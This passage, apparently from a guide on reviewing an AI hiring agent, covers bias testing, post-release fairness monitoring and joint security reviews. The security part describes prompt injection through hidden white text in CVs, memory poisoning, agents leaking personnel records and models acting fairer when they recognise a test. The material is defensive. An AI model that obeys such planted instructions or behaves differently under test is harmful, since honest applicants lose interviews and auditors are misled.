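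Next, the agent chooses its tools. It might open personnel records more often for women with career breaks and so find more reasons to doubt them. Morla and colleagues tested a simple version of this by letting models request more information before deciding. In hiring, their main model did so in 17 per cent of cases with Black women's names and 8 per cent with white women's names, but the difference could have been due to chance. The models never received the extra information, so the test could not show whether it would have changed the decision.

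An agent's memory can carry old preferences into new decisions. Gharat and colleagues created 1,000 fictional recruiters, gave each a history of shortlisted candidates, and had an agent rank 20 people for a job. They measured the share of a reader's attention that men would receive, giving more weight to higher places in the ranking. In one experiment with ten men and ten women, the agent's re-ranking raised men's share from 53 to 58 per cent when the recruiter's history favoured men, and lowered it from 52 to 40 per cent when the history favoured women.

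When memory shaped every step, including the search, men's share was 69 per cent for the first type of recruiter and 21 per cent for the second. These figures exaggerate the effect of memory. The researchers based the histories on the real balance of men and women in each profession, so recruiters who had chosen men were more likely to be hiring in professions with many men. The experiment with equal numbers is better evidence, although it doesn't remove every difference between professions.

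Deleting explicit signs of gender helped, and re-ranking then hardly changed men's share of attention. But words such as "actress" and "husband" remained in the data. Gharat and colleagues also report that memory made the agent's suggestions more useful, raising their average similarity to the recruiter's earlier choices from 0.41 to 0.52. An agent that repeats a recruiter's prejudice scores higher on this measure, so a company should not use the score to justify keeping the memory.

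In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how memory changes an agent over time. They simulated 100 exchanges with a user and put prejudiced remarks in up to 30 per cent of them. Every 20 exchanges, they tested whether the agent gave different scores to people who differed only by group. Bias stayed nearly stable in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash but increased in larger open models. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with one memory system, the typical difference between groups' average scores grew by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale.

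A general instruction to ignore biased memories had limited effect in that study. Having a second model label biased memories before the main model used them worked better, cutting the increase to 2.55 points. The second model had to be capable enough to recognise the bias; a small one made the increase slightly larger. Testers should therefore run the hiring agent on the same applications twice, first with an empty memory and then with several months of realistic recruiter comments in memory, including some prejudiced ones.

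Many agents then pass a summary to another agent, which sees only that summary. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four older models write nearly a million summaries of fictional résumés under names from eight groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the candidate's fit for the job. The name made little difference to the facts but sometimes changed the assessment. In one example, a candidate for chief executive had "the ability to direct staff" under one name and only "staff management" under another.

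Two models then scored the candidates. Some groups did consistently better than others when the models read the full résumés. These differences almost disappeared when the models read only the assessment sentence, but individual results became less stable. For one of the scoring models, the share of name pairs in which only one version passed was 2.9 per cent with the full résumé, 4.4 per cent with the full summary and 10.2 per cent with only the assessment sentence. A comparison of group averages would have missed this instability because no group consistently lost, even though an applicant who missed an interview because of it would have been treated arbitrarily.

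Nghiem and colleagues also found a simple way to identify such cases. Of the assessments that changed unusually strongly when the applicant's name changed, 72 to 88 per cent also changed unusually strongly when a model wrote them again under the same name. The company could therefore run each application twice under the same name and send those with very different results to a recruiter, without needing any data on sex or ethnicity.

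At the end of the run, the agent turns its score into a decision. If many applicants score close to the cut-off, a small difference in scores between groups can lead to a large difference in how many advance. For one model that Morla and colleagues tested, the average scores of the highest and lowest groups were less than three points apart, but the model advanced 65 per cent of candidates with Black women's names and 50 per cent with white men's names. The impact ratio was 0.77, just below the four-fifths level. The testers of the hiring agent should therefore compare invitations as well as scores, and try several cut-offs.

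### Testing the whole agent

The safest approach is to test complete runs of the agent. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) compared single model calls with a two-agent procedure, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the single call, a model read both the résumé and the job description and made a decision. In the two-agent procedure, one agent saw only the résumé and the other saw only the job description. The agents exchanged messages, and then fixed rules turned their scores into a decision.

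The two methods passed different applicants. Gao and Jiang ran 191 borderline applications three times in single calls and three times with two agents. GPT-5.5 passed 4.5 per cent of them in single calls and 26.2 per cent with two agents. They then lowered the pass mark for single calls so that both methods passed the same number. After that change, 43 applications passed every time in single calls and 36 passed every time with two agents, but only 24 were in both groups. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were similar.

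The experiment tested complete agent runs and shows that the same model can choose different people when the procedure changes, so a vendor's bias test of the model can't replace a test of the agent. It doesn't show whether agents are more or less biased than single calls, because it did not compare demographic groups and its résumés are unsuitable for doing so. Morla and colleagues did compare groups, but each decision in their study was a single call, even in the conditions that imitated a panel discussion or a request for information, so neither study compared groups over complete agent runs.

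A test of the whole hiring agent could work like this:

1. The testers give the agent its real instructions and tools, but replace the email system with one that only records what the agent tries to send.
2. They load a fixed memory and restore it before every run. Otherwise the agent might remember the man's version of an application when it reads the woman's.
3. They run each version several times to separate bias from noise.
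4. They record the searches, the files the agent opened, the summaries, the score and the decision, and compare them between versions.
5. If they find a difference, they rerun the agent from different steps, changing the name at one step only, to locate the cause.

With 100 applications, two versions and three repetitions, this would take 600 complete runs. Each run would cost more than a single model call. The two-agent procedure in Gao and Jiang's experiment typically needed eight calls for one decision. Testers could save money by using many simple tests to find suspicious job types or signals, then examining those more closely with complete runs.

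According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), employers often combine hiring technology from several vendors, which makes it hard to find the source of bias. If one vendor's software reads the CVs and another's ranks them, the employer may be able to examine only what passes between the two. The employer can still test the whole agent and refuse to release it, even if neither vendor accepts that its part is at fault.

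### What a passed test leaves open

A test may be too small to find a real difference. The four differences that Morla and colleagues found in hiring became statistically significant only when the researchers increased the number of profiles from 12 to 24. A company should work out in advance how large a gap its test could detect, and report that figure with the result. A finding of "no significant difference" means much less if the test would probably have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

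The result also applies only to the groups, jobs and signals tested. An agent can produce equal results across sexes and across ethnic groups but still disadvantage women of one ethnicity. Testing every combination is impossible, but testers can use the impact assessment to choose which to include, for example former employees who have taken sick leave.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, for example from invented employers, stock names or CVs that are too tidy. If it then took more care to be fair, the test would not show how it treats real applicants. Morla and colleagues sent every version of an application separately, so the model could not see that they were being compared. This removes one clue, but the model could still notice that an applicant is fictional.

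Karvonen and Marks's results fit this explanation, since their models were fairer in the simple test than in the realistic one, and the simple test resembles well-known fairness tests. But the details added to the realistic test could also have changed the decisions for other reasons, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these causes. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle the question, because a model that leaves race out of its explanations could also leave out that it suspects a test.

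Testers can make a test harder for the agent to detect by using real past applications, with permission and with identifying details replaced, and running them through the same systems as live ones. They can also mix test applications with live ones during a trial in which recruiters still make every decision. If the agent treats groups more equally in the announced test than in the trial, the company should rely on the trial results.

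## How is bias monitored after release?

A bias test before release covers one version of an agent and one set of applications. The agent's results can change once people start using it, so the company has to keep measuring.

### Why results change in use

Results can change because different people apply. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has a model that recommends candidates to its recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* followed this model for 27 months, during which Jobindex never retrained it. On average, women appeared among its top recommendations at about 70 per cent of the rate for men, but this figure rose by more than 5 percentage points over the period, probably because the mix of people with CVs in the database had changed. That change helped women, but a different one could harm some applicants. If the company behind the hiring agent began to advertise part-time jobs,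 more people returning from parental leave might apply, and a weakness in how the agent handles career breaks would affect more applicants.

Updates can suddenly change an agent's results. A vendor may replace the language model behind the agent, or a manager may add a paragraph about company culture to its instructions. If the vendor doesn't announce its update, the customer may notice a change in invitation rates before learning the cause.

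An agent's memory changes more gradually. Ma and colleagues put prejudiced remarks into simulated conversations and tested whether one kind of prejudice affects others. In about 70 per cent of the combinations they tried, the remarks increased bias in a different area. For example, remarks that poor people are unreliable often led the agent to treat ethnic minorities more harshly in hiring tasks. Remarks about age were an exception and tended to reduce other biases. The researchers planted the remarks deliberately, so the effect in a real company depends on what its recruiters write. Still, a company that finds remarks about one group in an agent's memory should check the agent's results for other groups too.

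An agent's decisions affect the data later used to judge it. If the agent wrongly marks down people with career breaks, the company will hire few of them and have little evidence that they do well. A developer who then adjusts the agent to favour people who resemble successful employees would reinforce the mistake. Jobindex's model may similarly have learned old biases from the years when recruiters still saw candidates' names and photos.

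### A monitoring plan for the hiring agent

Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, providers will have to monitor their systems after release. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska et al., 2026) notes that the AI Act does not specify how to design this monitoring. The European Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, made the template voluntary. The Commission must publish it by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to hiring.

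A plan for the hiring agent could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Outcome logged | The agent's score and proposal, the recruiter's decision, and the versions of the model, instructions and memory |
| Groups compared | Women and men, age bands, ethnic groups, and former employees against other applicants |
| Interval | A running statistical test on each new batch of decisions, a monthly report, and paired test applications every month and after each update |
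| Alarm threshold | Investigate if the impact ratio over the past six months is below 0.8; stop using the scores if the running test or the paired applications confirm a difference |
| Person responsible | An analyst outside the recruitment team calculates the figures, and the head of recruitment must act on them |
| Action on alarm | Recruiters read applications without the scores while testers look for the cause, and they reconsider people the agent passed over for jobs that are still open |

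The log should record both the agent's proposal and the recruiter's decision, because either can hide a problem in the other. When Jobindex recruiters reviewed the model's recommendations, women appeared among the people they contacted at 85 per cent of the rate for men. Among the model's top recommendations for the same jobs, the figure was 71 per cent. A company that logged only the final contacts would have missed much of the model's bias.

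The plan has two thresholds because the responses take different amounts of work. An analyst can investigate a doubtful figure in a day or two, so a few false alarms do little harm. Going back to reading every application takes recruiters far more time, so that step should require stronger evidence.

Removing the apparent cause of bias may not end it. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated a hiring panel of several agents and gave one of them biased instructions for two rounds of discussion. The bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the instructions were removed. If the hiring agent works with other agents or keeps notes, the company should also clear anything stored while the fault was active, after saving a copy for the investigation. It should then repeat the bias test before recruiters rely on the scores again.

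### What one month's figures can show

Suppose the hiring agent receives 200 applications a month, 120 from Group A and 80 from Group B, and its true invitation rates are 25 and 18 per cent, as in the test before release. In an average month, it would invite 30 people from Group A and about 14 from Group B.

An analyst could test each month's gap at the 5 per cent level, raising an alarm only if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. This test would detect the real difference in only about 22 per cent of months. In the other months, the analyst would report "no significant difference" even though the agent was treating the groups differently.

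The probability that a test detects a real difference is called its power. To reach 80 per cent power, the company would need this many applications:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 1,090

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The 0.6 and 0.4 are the two groups' shares of the applications, and 0.07 is the gap. Collecting 1,090 applications would take more than five months. By then, the agent would have invited about 30 fewer people from Group B than if it had invited them at Group A's rate.

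The four-fifths rule is more sensitive, but it gives many false alarms when there are so few applications. If the true rate were 22 per cent for both groups, Group B's observed rate would fall below four-fifths of Group A's in about 21 per cent of months. Group A's would fall below four-fifths of Group B's almost as often, so an analyst who checked both directions would get a false warning in about four months out of ten.

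Combining six months of data lowers the chance of a false warning about Group B from 21 per cent to about 3 per cent, and raises the chance of detecting the real gap from about 65 to 82 per cent. The plan therefore uses a six-month ratio for its first threshold.

Monthly figures can also suggest an improvement that isn't there. In the last two months of the Jobindex data, recruiters who searched without the model's help contacted women and men at almost equal rates. They had received no training that would explain this, and the upward trend over the whole period could have been due to chance. Workload may also have affected the figures, because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods.

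Repeating the test every month also makes false alarms more likely. If the agent treats both groups equally, each test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Over twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²), and it is higher if the company also compares age bands and ethnic groups. The company could divide the 5 per cent level by twelve for each test, but each month's test would then detect the real gap only about 5 per cent of the time.

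### Tests that allow continuous checking

Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated checking. An analyst can look at the results after every decision and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed such a test around an imaginary gambler who bets that the system is unfair. In outline, it works like this:

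1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next two decisions, one from each group, the gambler chooses a stake between −0.5 and 0.5, based on earlier decisions. A positive stake is a bet that the agent favours Group A.
3. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + stake × (A's result − B's result), where an invitation counts as 1 and a rejection as 0.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05, the test concludes that the agent treats the groups differently. Otherwise, the gambler bets again.

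With a stake of 0.2, the wealth grows by 20 per cent when the agent invites only the person from Group A and shrinks by 20 per cent when it invites only the person from Group B. It doesn't change when both get the same result. If the agent invites both groups at the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely, so the gambler can't expect to make money with any strategy. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching 20, however long the betting continues.

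If the agent favours one group, the wealth tends to grow. For rates of 25 and 18 per cent, the best stake is about 0.21, and the wealth then grows by roughly 0.7 per cent per pair, so it takes about 410 pairs to reach 20. The hiring agent produces at most 80 pairs a month, so this would take about five months, and somewhat longer in practice because the gambler has to learn the best stake from the data.

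The advantage of a sequential test is that nobody has to choose the waiting time in advance, though it doesn't find a moderate gap much faster than an ordinary test with enough data. If an update caused Group B's rate to fall to 5 per cent, a gambler betting the maximum of 0.5 would need only about 43 pairs to detect the gap, or just over two weeks of applications.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. The ordinary tests gave far too many false alarms when the researchers did not correct for repetition, and were usually slower than the betting test when they did. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the betting test detected the change. The test might miss a brief gap, since it guarantees detection only if the gap persists.

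The basic test checks for any difference between groups, which is too strict for hiring. Even the improved agent from the earlier example had overall rates 2.5 points apart, because the groups had different shares of qualified applicants. The company could therefore tolerate a gap of up to three points. The paper provides a version of the test that allows for such a gap, in which the gambler plays two games, one for each direction, and must reach a wealth of 40 in either.

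This tolerance makes detection much slower. If the true gap is seven points, only four of them exceed the tolerance, and even with the best stake the test would need about 1,550 pairs. At 200 applications a month, collecting them would take more than a year and a half, so a company of that size can't rely on invitation rates alone to find a moderate difference.

A vendor could get more data by pooling results from many customers, but pooling can hide problems at individual employers. If one customer's agent favours men and another's favours women, the two gaps may cancel out. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines data from the hiring-assessment vendor pymetrics, argues that analysts should test each position separately for this kind of vendor. The paper counts a gap as adverse impact only if it is both large enough to matter and statistically significant, and also reports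 results corrected for the large number of positions tested.

### When group data is missing

All these calculations require the company to know which group each applicant belongs to. The company often doesn't know this, sometimes for good reasons. In September 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender so that recruiters could not take them into account, which also made bias harder to measure.

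The most direct solution is to ask applicants which group they belong to and keep their answers from both the agent and the recruiters. Some people won't answer, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose everyone in Group A answers, but in Group B all the invited applicants answer and only half of the rejected ones do. Group B's invitation rate would then appear to be just over 30 per cent instead of 18, and the agent would seem to favour Group B even though it disadvantages that group.

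A company can also infer group membership. Jobindex used about 600,000 records with a stated gender to identify which first names usually belong to women and which to men. When the researchers tested this method on people whose gender they knew, it classified 94.5 per cent of them, almost always correctly. But it classified only about 62 per cent of the CVs without a stated gender, judging by the published shares, and almost 23 per cent of all CVs were left without a label. The researchers repeated their analysis using only stated genders and found the same trends. Other companies could run the same check.

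Ethnicity is harder to infer. Analysts in the United States often combine a person's surname with the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each group. This method is especially likely to misclassify a Black applicant who has a common surname and lives in a mostly white area. Names and addresses reveal little about disability or sexual orientation.

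Even random mistakes in assigning people to groups make an agent look fairer than it is, because they mix the two groups. If an inference method put one in five of the hiring agent's applicants in the wrong group, the measured invitation rates would be about 24 and 20 per cent instead of 25 and 18. The impact ratio would rise from 0.72 to 0.83, and the agent would pass the four-fifths rule.

### What EU law allows

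In the EU, data protection law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as sensitive data and normally forbids companies from processing them. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so they are easier to use for monitoring. Employers usually cannot rely on consent to process sensitive data, because applicants may feel that refusing would hurt their chances.

He et al. wrote in February 2026 that the AI Act gave no explicit legal basis for using sensitive data to monitor bias after release. The Digital Omnibus has since added one in Article 4a. According to the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026), deployers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The article mentions systems whose outputs influence their later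 inputs, which would include an agent that learns from its own past decisions.

To use sensitive data, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonyms and access controls, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission had proposed a standard of "necessity", which the Council and Parliament tightened to strict necessity.

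Article 4a permits deployers to monitor for bias but does not require them to. It is less clear whether providers of high-risk systems may routinely monitor live results, because their permission refers to the Act's rules on training, validation and testing data. A company that builds and uses its own hiring agent could probably rely on its role as deployer, but a vendor might have to leave the monitoring to its customers.

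He and colleagues developed another approach with the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. An independent third party asks candidates for their data after they receive their result, so they feel less pressure to agree. The third party and the platform then use multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, to calculate each group's figures without revealing individuals' data to each other. The team built a monitoring dashboard and tested the method on a platform with more than 10 million candidates.

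This approach may still be useful for companies that can't meet the conditions of Article 4a, or whose applicants don't trust them with such data. But asking after the decision could leave even more answers missing, since people who have just been rejected have little reason to help. The platform's staff also wanted the dashboard to show the minimum number of candidates needed to draw conclusions from a comparison. The hiring agent would often have too few candidates in a month to meet that minimum, especially from small ethnic groups.

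### Paired probes on the live agent

Paired probes rerun the pre-release paired tests on the live agent. Missing group data is not a problem because testers choose the group themselves. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the same idea to individual decisions in applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to manage applications.

Probes need far fewer applications than a comparison of invitation rates, because the two versions of each application have the same qualifications. Suppose testers run 200 pairs, and the agent invites only the man's version in 12 and only the woman's in two, a difference of five percentage points. If the agent had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time. The testers could get this result in a day, whereas the monthly invitation rates might not reveal a gap of that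 size for most of a year.

Testers can also decide how many probes to run as they go. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops sequential tests for auditors who want a reliable answer from as few queries to a live system as possible. It also covers audits that can see the system's scores. The hiring agent's scores could reveal a growing difference before it affects any invitations.

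The company should run the probes on a copy of the agent, as it did before release, so that fictional applicants don't take interview places. The copy needs the live agent's current model, instructions and memory, or the test will miss what the agent has learned since release. The company should also run the probes before it installs an update, while it can still keep the old version.

Probes can't replace the comparison of real outcomes, because they still miss indirect effects such as a penalty for career breaks.

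### Complaints and appeals

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. An applicant might report that the agent misread a foreign qualification, and an analyst could then check how it handled other applicants with similar qualifications. One well-documented case may justify an investigation even if the statistics show no sign of bias.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes sequential tests that look for patterns in individuals' reports to identify groups that a system may be harming. Health authorities already use sequential tests to monitor reports of side effects from vaccines and medical devices. Article 85 of the AI Act also lets people complain to a regulator.

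The hiring agent rejects about 156 people a month, so if one in a hundred complained, the company would have only about 19 complaints a year to analyse. Suppose 14 of them came from Group B, which makes up about 42 per cent of rejected applicants. If both groups complained at the same rate, the chance of 14 or more coming from Group B would be less than 1 per cent.

A higher complaint rate from Group B would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the agent was biased, because some groups may complain more readily than others. The company can partly allow for this by comparing Group B's current complaint rate with the group's earlier rate. A sudden rise after an update would be more informative than a long-standing difference between groups.

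Appeals can also help reveal bias. If recruiters reread the appealed applications and reverse 30 per cent of Group B's rejections but only 10 per cent of Group A's, the agent may be making more mistakes about Group B. Many rejected applicants don't know that an agent scored them, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that the agent is fair. Recruiters should still reread a random sample of rejected applications.

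### Results from real deployments

Few companies publish how their systems treat different groups over time, but Jobindex does. Its breakdown by job category shows differences that an overall figure can hide. Recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 85 per cent of the 87 categories, including childcare, where women made up almost 64 per cent of the CVs.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send employers a shortlist. The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in either year would have given a poor estimate of the gap in the other.

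Overall, outcomes for women and men did not differ statistically, but some smaller groups did much worse. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 79 per cent of men's. Non-binary candidates' rate was less than a third of men's, although there were only 285 of them in the data. No one aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Selection rates cannot show this absence because they only count people in the data. The company behind the hiring agent should also compare its applicants with the local workforce.

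Gender was missing from 24 per cent of the audit's records. The data also didn't include candidates' qualifications or experience, so some of the differences may have legitimate explanations. The agency had no record of which profiles the platform left out of its search results and did not systematically track what happened to people after they were shortlisted. An auditor can't recover such information years later, so a company has to decide before release what to log. Galdón-Clavell works for the auditing firm Eticas, which has a commercial interest in her conclusion that companies need continuous monitoring, but the change in the gender gap supports that conclusion.

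Microsoft describes extensive monitoring after release, but mostly for security and safety. It received more than 11,000 reports of possible problems in 2025, and more than 600 became full safety or security cases. Its breakdown of these cases has a category for harm caused by AI (13 per cent of cases), but none for unequal treatment of groups. Microsoft also has an AI assistant that helps its human resources staff answer employees' questions. It says the team tracks adoption, satisfaction and performance, but does not report whether the assistant works equally well for different groups of employees.

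People using the Jobindex model and the Barcelona system run the searches and choose whom to contact or shortlist themselves, so neither tool is an agent in the sense used here. The evidence that agents' memory and their interactions with each other can increase bias over time still comes from simulations.

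## How does the review work together with the security review?

Security reviewers look for ways to attack or misuse an agent, while responsible AI reviewers also look for harm that nobody intends. The two jobs overlap. For example, an attack on a hiring agent usually hurts applicants, and a defence against such attacks can treat some applicants worse than others.

### What security reviewers examine

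Security reviewers usually start with identity and permissions. An agent should have its own account, so that the log shows which actions were the agent's, and that account should have access only to what the task requires. If the hiring agent ran under a human resources manager's account, anyone who took control of the agent could do whatever the manager can. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) describes ten configuration mistakes that the company sees in practice, including sharing agents too widely, leaving them open to people who haven't logged in, and giving them excessive privileges. Most of these mistakes are well-meant and look harmless until someone exploits them.

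Reviewers then check which data the agent can read and where copies end up. Microsoft (2026) warns that AI systems combine previously separate data and tools on one platform and may leave copies of sensitive data in temporary storage. This makes it harder to ensure that the company uses data only for its original purpose. For example, a personnel file that the hiring agent opened for one applicant could still be in temporary storage when the agent scores the next applicant.

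In threat modelling, reviewers go through the design and work out what could go wrong before anyone tests it. The agent-specific problems that Microsoft looks for could affect the hiring agent like this:

- Tool misuse: the agent attaches an applicant's whole record to an invitation.
- Permission escalation: the agent can't open pay data, so it asks another agent that can.
- Memory poisoning: a CV gets the agent to store a false note, which influences later scores.
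- Interference between agents: a scheduling agent cancels interviews that the hiring agent has just arranged.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, checks whether such attacks work. Microsoft says its AI Red Team ran more than 100 such tests in 2025. Reviewers also check that they could reconstruct an attack from the log and that someone can shut the agent down safely. If the company stops the hiring agent halfway through a batch, it needs to know who has already received an invitation.

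Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the security process for its product teams, now covers threat modelling, monitoring, memory protection, agent identity, model publishing and shutdown for AI systems. Microsoft's announcement lists these areas but not the tests an agent must pass.

A more detailed list of risks comes from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* gives short definitions, which the table paraphrases:

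| Risk | What happens | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Planted instructions redirect the agent | A CV tells it to send out personnel records |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely | It emails all 200 applicants instead of one |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits access the agent has inherited | A recruiter uses it to see pay data |
| Supply chain weakness | Someone tampers with an outside tool or agent | A CV-reading plug-in copies applications to a stranger |
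| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code nobody meant it to run | An attachment starts a program |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored information skews later decisions | A planted note favours one college |
| Insecure messages between agents | Someone fakes or alters a message | A forged message cancels an interview |
| Cascading failure | One fault spreads through several systems | A wrong date in one record leads to a chain of rejections |
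| Exploitation of human trust | People approve something unsafe because they trust the agent | A recruiter accepts a polished but false summary |
| Rogue agent | The agent drifts or is compromised and exceeds its role | It rejects people it should only score |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of its ten risks. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, according to OWASP (2025), and some of them sell security products for agents. The list is therefore better evidence of what experts worry about than of how often each problem occurs. None of the ten risks covers an agent that works as intended but treats groups unequally.

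### An attack that is also unfair

An applicant can add white text to the white background of a CV, telling the agent to rate the candidate as excellent. The recruiter can't see the text, but the agent reads it. This takes little skill. Microsoft (2025) notes that an attacker needs no special file format and that the risk exists whenever an outsider controls part of what the model reads. Every application a hiring agent reads carries this risk because the applicant controls its content.

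If the two reviews are separate, both could miss this trick. A security tester might check whether a CV can make the agent send out personnel records, find that it can't, and record a pass. A bias tester would compare two clean copies of an application under different names and also find nothing wrong. The hiring agent invites about 44 people a month to interview. If there are only 44 places and the trick works for four applicants, four honest applicants lose their interviews.

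The honest applicants who lose out may come from any group, so the impact ratio might not change. It would change if the trick spread mainly among one group, for example through a students' forum. The analyst who monitors bias would then see a growing gap even though the agent had not changed.

A recruiter's approval offers little protection against hidden text that distorts an agent's output. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a scenario in which hidden text in a web link distorts the summary a finance analyst receives. The summary still looks reliable, so the analyst has no reason to question it. A recruiter who sees a high score and a fluent explanation would have no reason to question them either.

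The security and responsible AI teams could test together for hidden instructions in applications. They would run 100 past applications through the agent, add hidden instructions to ten of the low-scoring ones, and run all 100 again. The security testers would count how many of the ten now get an invitation, and the responsible AI testers would check which applicants lost theirs.

They should also try instructions that target the agent's memory. Microsoft's researchers have described "AI recommendation poisoning", in which links behind "summarize with AI" buttons contain instructions for an assistant to keep favouring certain sources or products. A CV could contain a similar instruction for the hiring agent to remember that one college produces the best candidates. This would affect every later applicant and would look like gradual drift to someone monitoring bias.

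The defence needs a fairness check too. Rejecting every CV that contains hidden text would also punish applicants whose documents include image descriptions for screen readers or leftover template text. It would be fairer to score only the visible text of every application and have a person look at any obvious attempt to cheat.

### Sharing a form, a risk list and a severity scale

Both reviews need many of the same facts, so the team should have to supply them only once:

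| Fact on the intake form | What security reviewers ask | What responsible AI reviewers ask |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads CVs from outsiders | Could a CV contain instructions? | Do applicants know that an agent reads them? |
| It opens personnel records | What could an attacker steal? | Could sick leave lower a score? |
| It remembers recruiters' choices | Could someone plant a false note? | Could old preferences affect new applicants? |
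| It sends emails | Could it send data to a stranger? | Does anyone check who didn't get an invitation? |

The reviewers also need a single description of the system that gives the versions of its model, instructions and tools. Otherwise, the security team might approve an agent that reads only CVs while the ethics reviewers assess a later version that also opens personnel records.

Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of dozens of legal and policy risks, in categories that include security, privacy and psychosocial harm. The catalogue corresponds to the company's "Bug Bar", a scale for deciding how serious a reported flaw is. When Microsoft adds a category to the Bug Bar, the shared terms help its teams coordinate before and after release.

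Microsoft's Bug Bar for AI began as a security scale with three categories of AI-specific vulnerabilities (Microsoft, 2023). The current version, Microsoft's classification of vulnerabilities and content for AI systems, also lists problems with AI output, including unequal treatment of demographic groups.

Microsoft rates the severity of prompt injections but not of fairness problems. A prompt injection is "Critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without anyone having to click, and "Important" if a user has to do something first. A CV that made the hiring agent email out personnel records would therefore probably be Critical if the agent sent emails by itself, and Important if a recruiter had to approve them. For a fairness problem, Microsoft decides only whether it is in scope for investigation, and describes this as an emerging field.

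If a company copied this system, a team that fixed problems in order of severity wouldn't know where to put a biased score. An additional Microsoft guide to security flaws in machine learning doesn't fill the gap because it covers only deliberate attacks. A company could instead rate every finding by what it does to people, whether or not there is an attacker:

| Finding | Attacker needed? | Consequence | Rating |
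|---|---|---|---|
| A CV makes the agent email out personnel records | Yes | Strangers learn about employees' health and pay, which nobody can undo | Critical |
| Hidden text raises a score | Yes | Honest applicants lose interviews | High |
| The agent invites 60% of qualified people in Group A and 50% in Group B | No | About 29 qualified people in Group B miss an interview each year | High |
| A CV makes the agent add a joke to its summary | Yes | A recruiter is briefly confused | Low |

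The ratings are a matter of judgment, so the two teams should agree on them before testing. Whoever decides on release then has one list of problems to consider.

The two reviews can share paperwork, but one team can't necessarily do both. Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, a guide for companies that adopt agents, lists as a common mistake treating responsible AI as only a security or compliance matter. Companies that do this can overlook fairness, explanations and employees' confidence in the system.

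A team that tests for both security problems and responsible AI harms may still miss some harms. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that Microsoft's red team tests for both, and that it defines the responsible AI harms with the Office of Responsible AI. The paper's examples of these harms are hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse content. An agent that produced none of these could still invite qualified women to interviews at a lower rate than qualified men, and detecting this requires a statistical comparison.

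### In sequence or in parallel

If the ethics and security reviews of the hiring agent each take three weeks, doing one after the other takes six. This order has the advantage that the second team examines a settled design, but its findings can undo the first team's work. If the ethics reviewers go second and have the personnel records removed, the security team has spent time testing access that no longer exists. If the security reviewers go second and add a filter, the earlier bias results may no longer apply.

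Running the reviews in parallel takes three weeks and lets each team use the other's findings straight away. A security tester who finds that the agent stores notes from CVs can tell the bias testers before they choose their test cases. However, the two teams may test different versions of the agent if the developers keep fixing problems during the reviews.

A mixed order avoids most of these problems. The ethics reviewers first spend a few days deciding whether the company should build the agent at all, since a refusal would save everyone else's work. Both teams then test the same frozen version in parallel. The developers make all the fixes at once, and the teams spend about a week repeating the tests that the fixes could affect. The whole process takes four to five weeks, and a company with a launch date will be tempted to skip the week of retesting.

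### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

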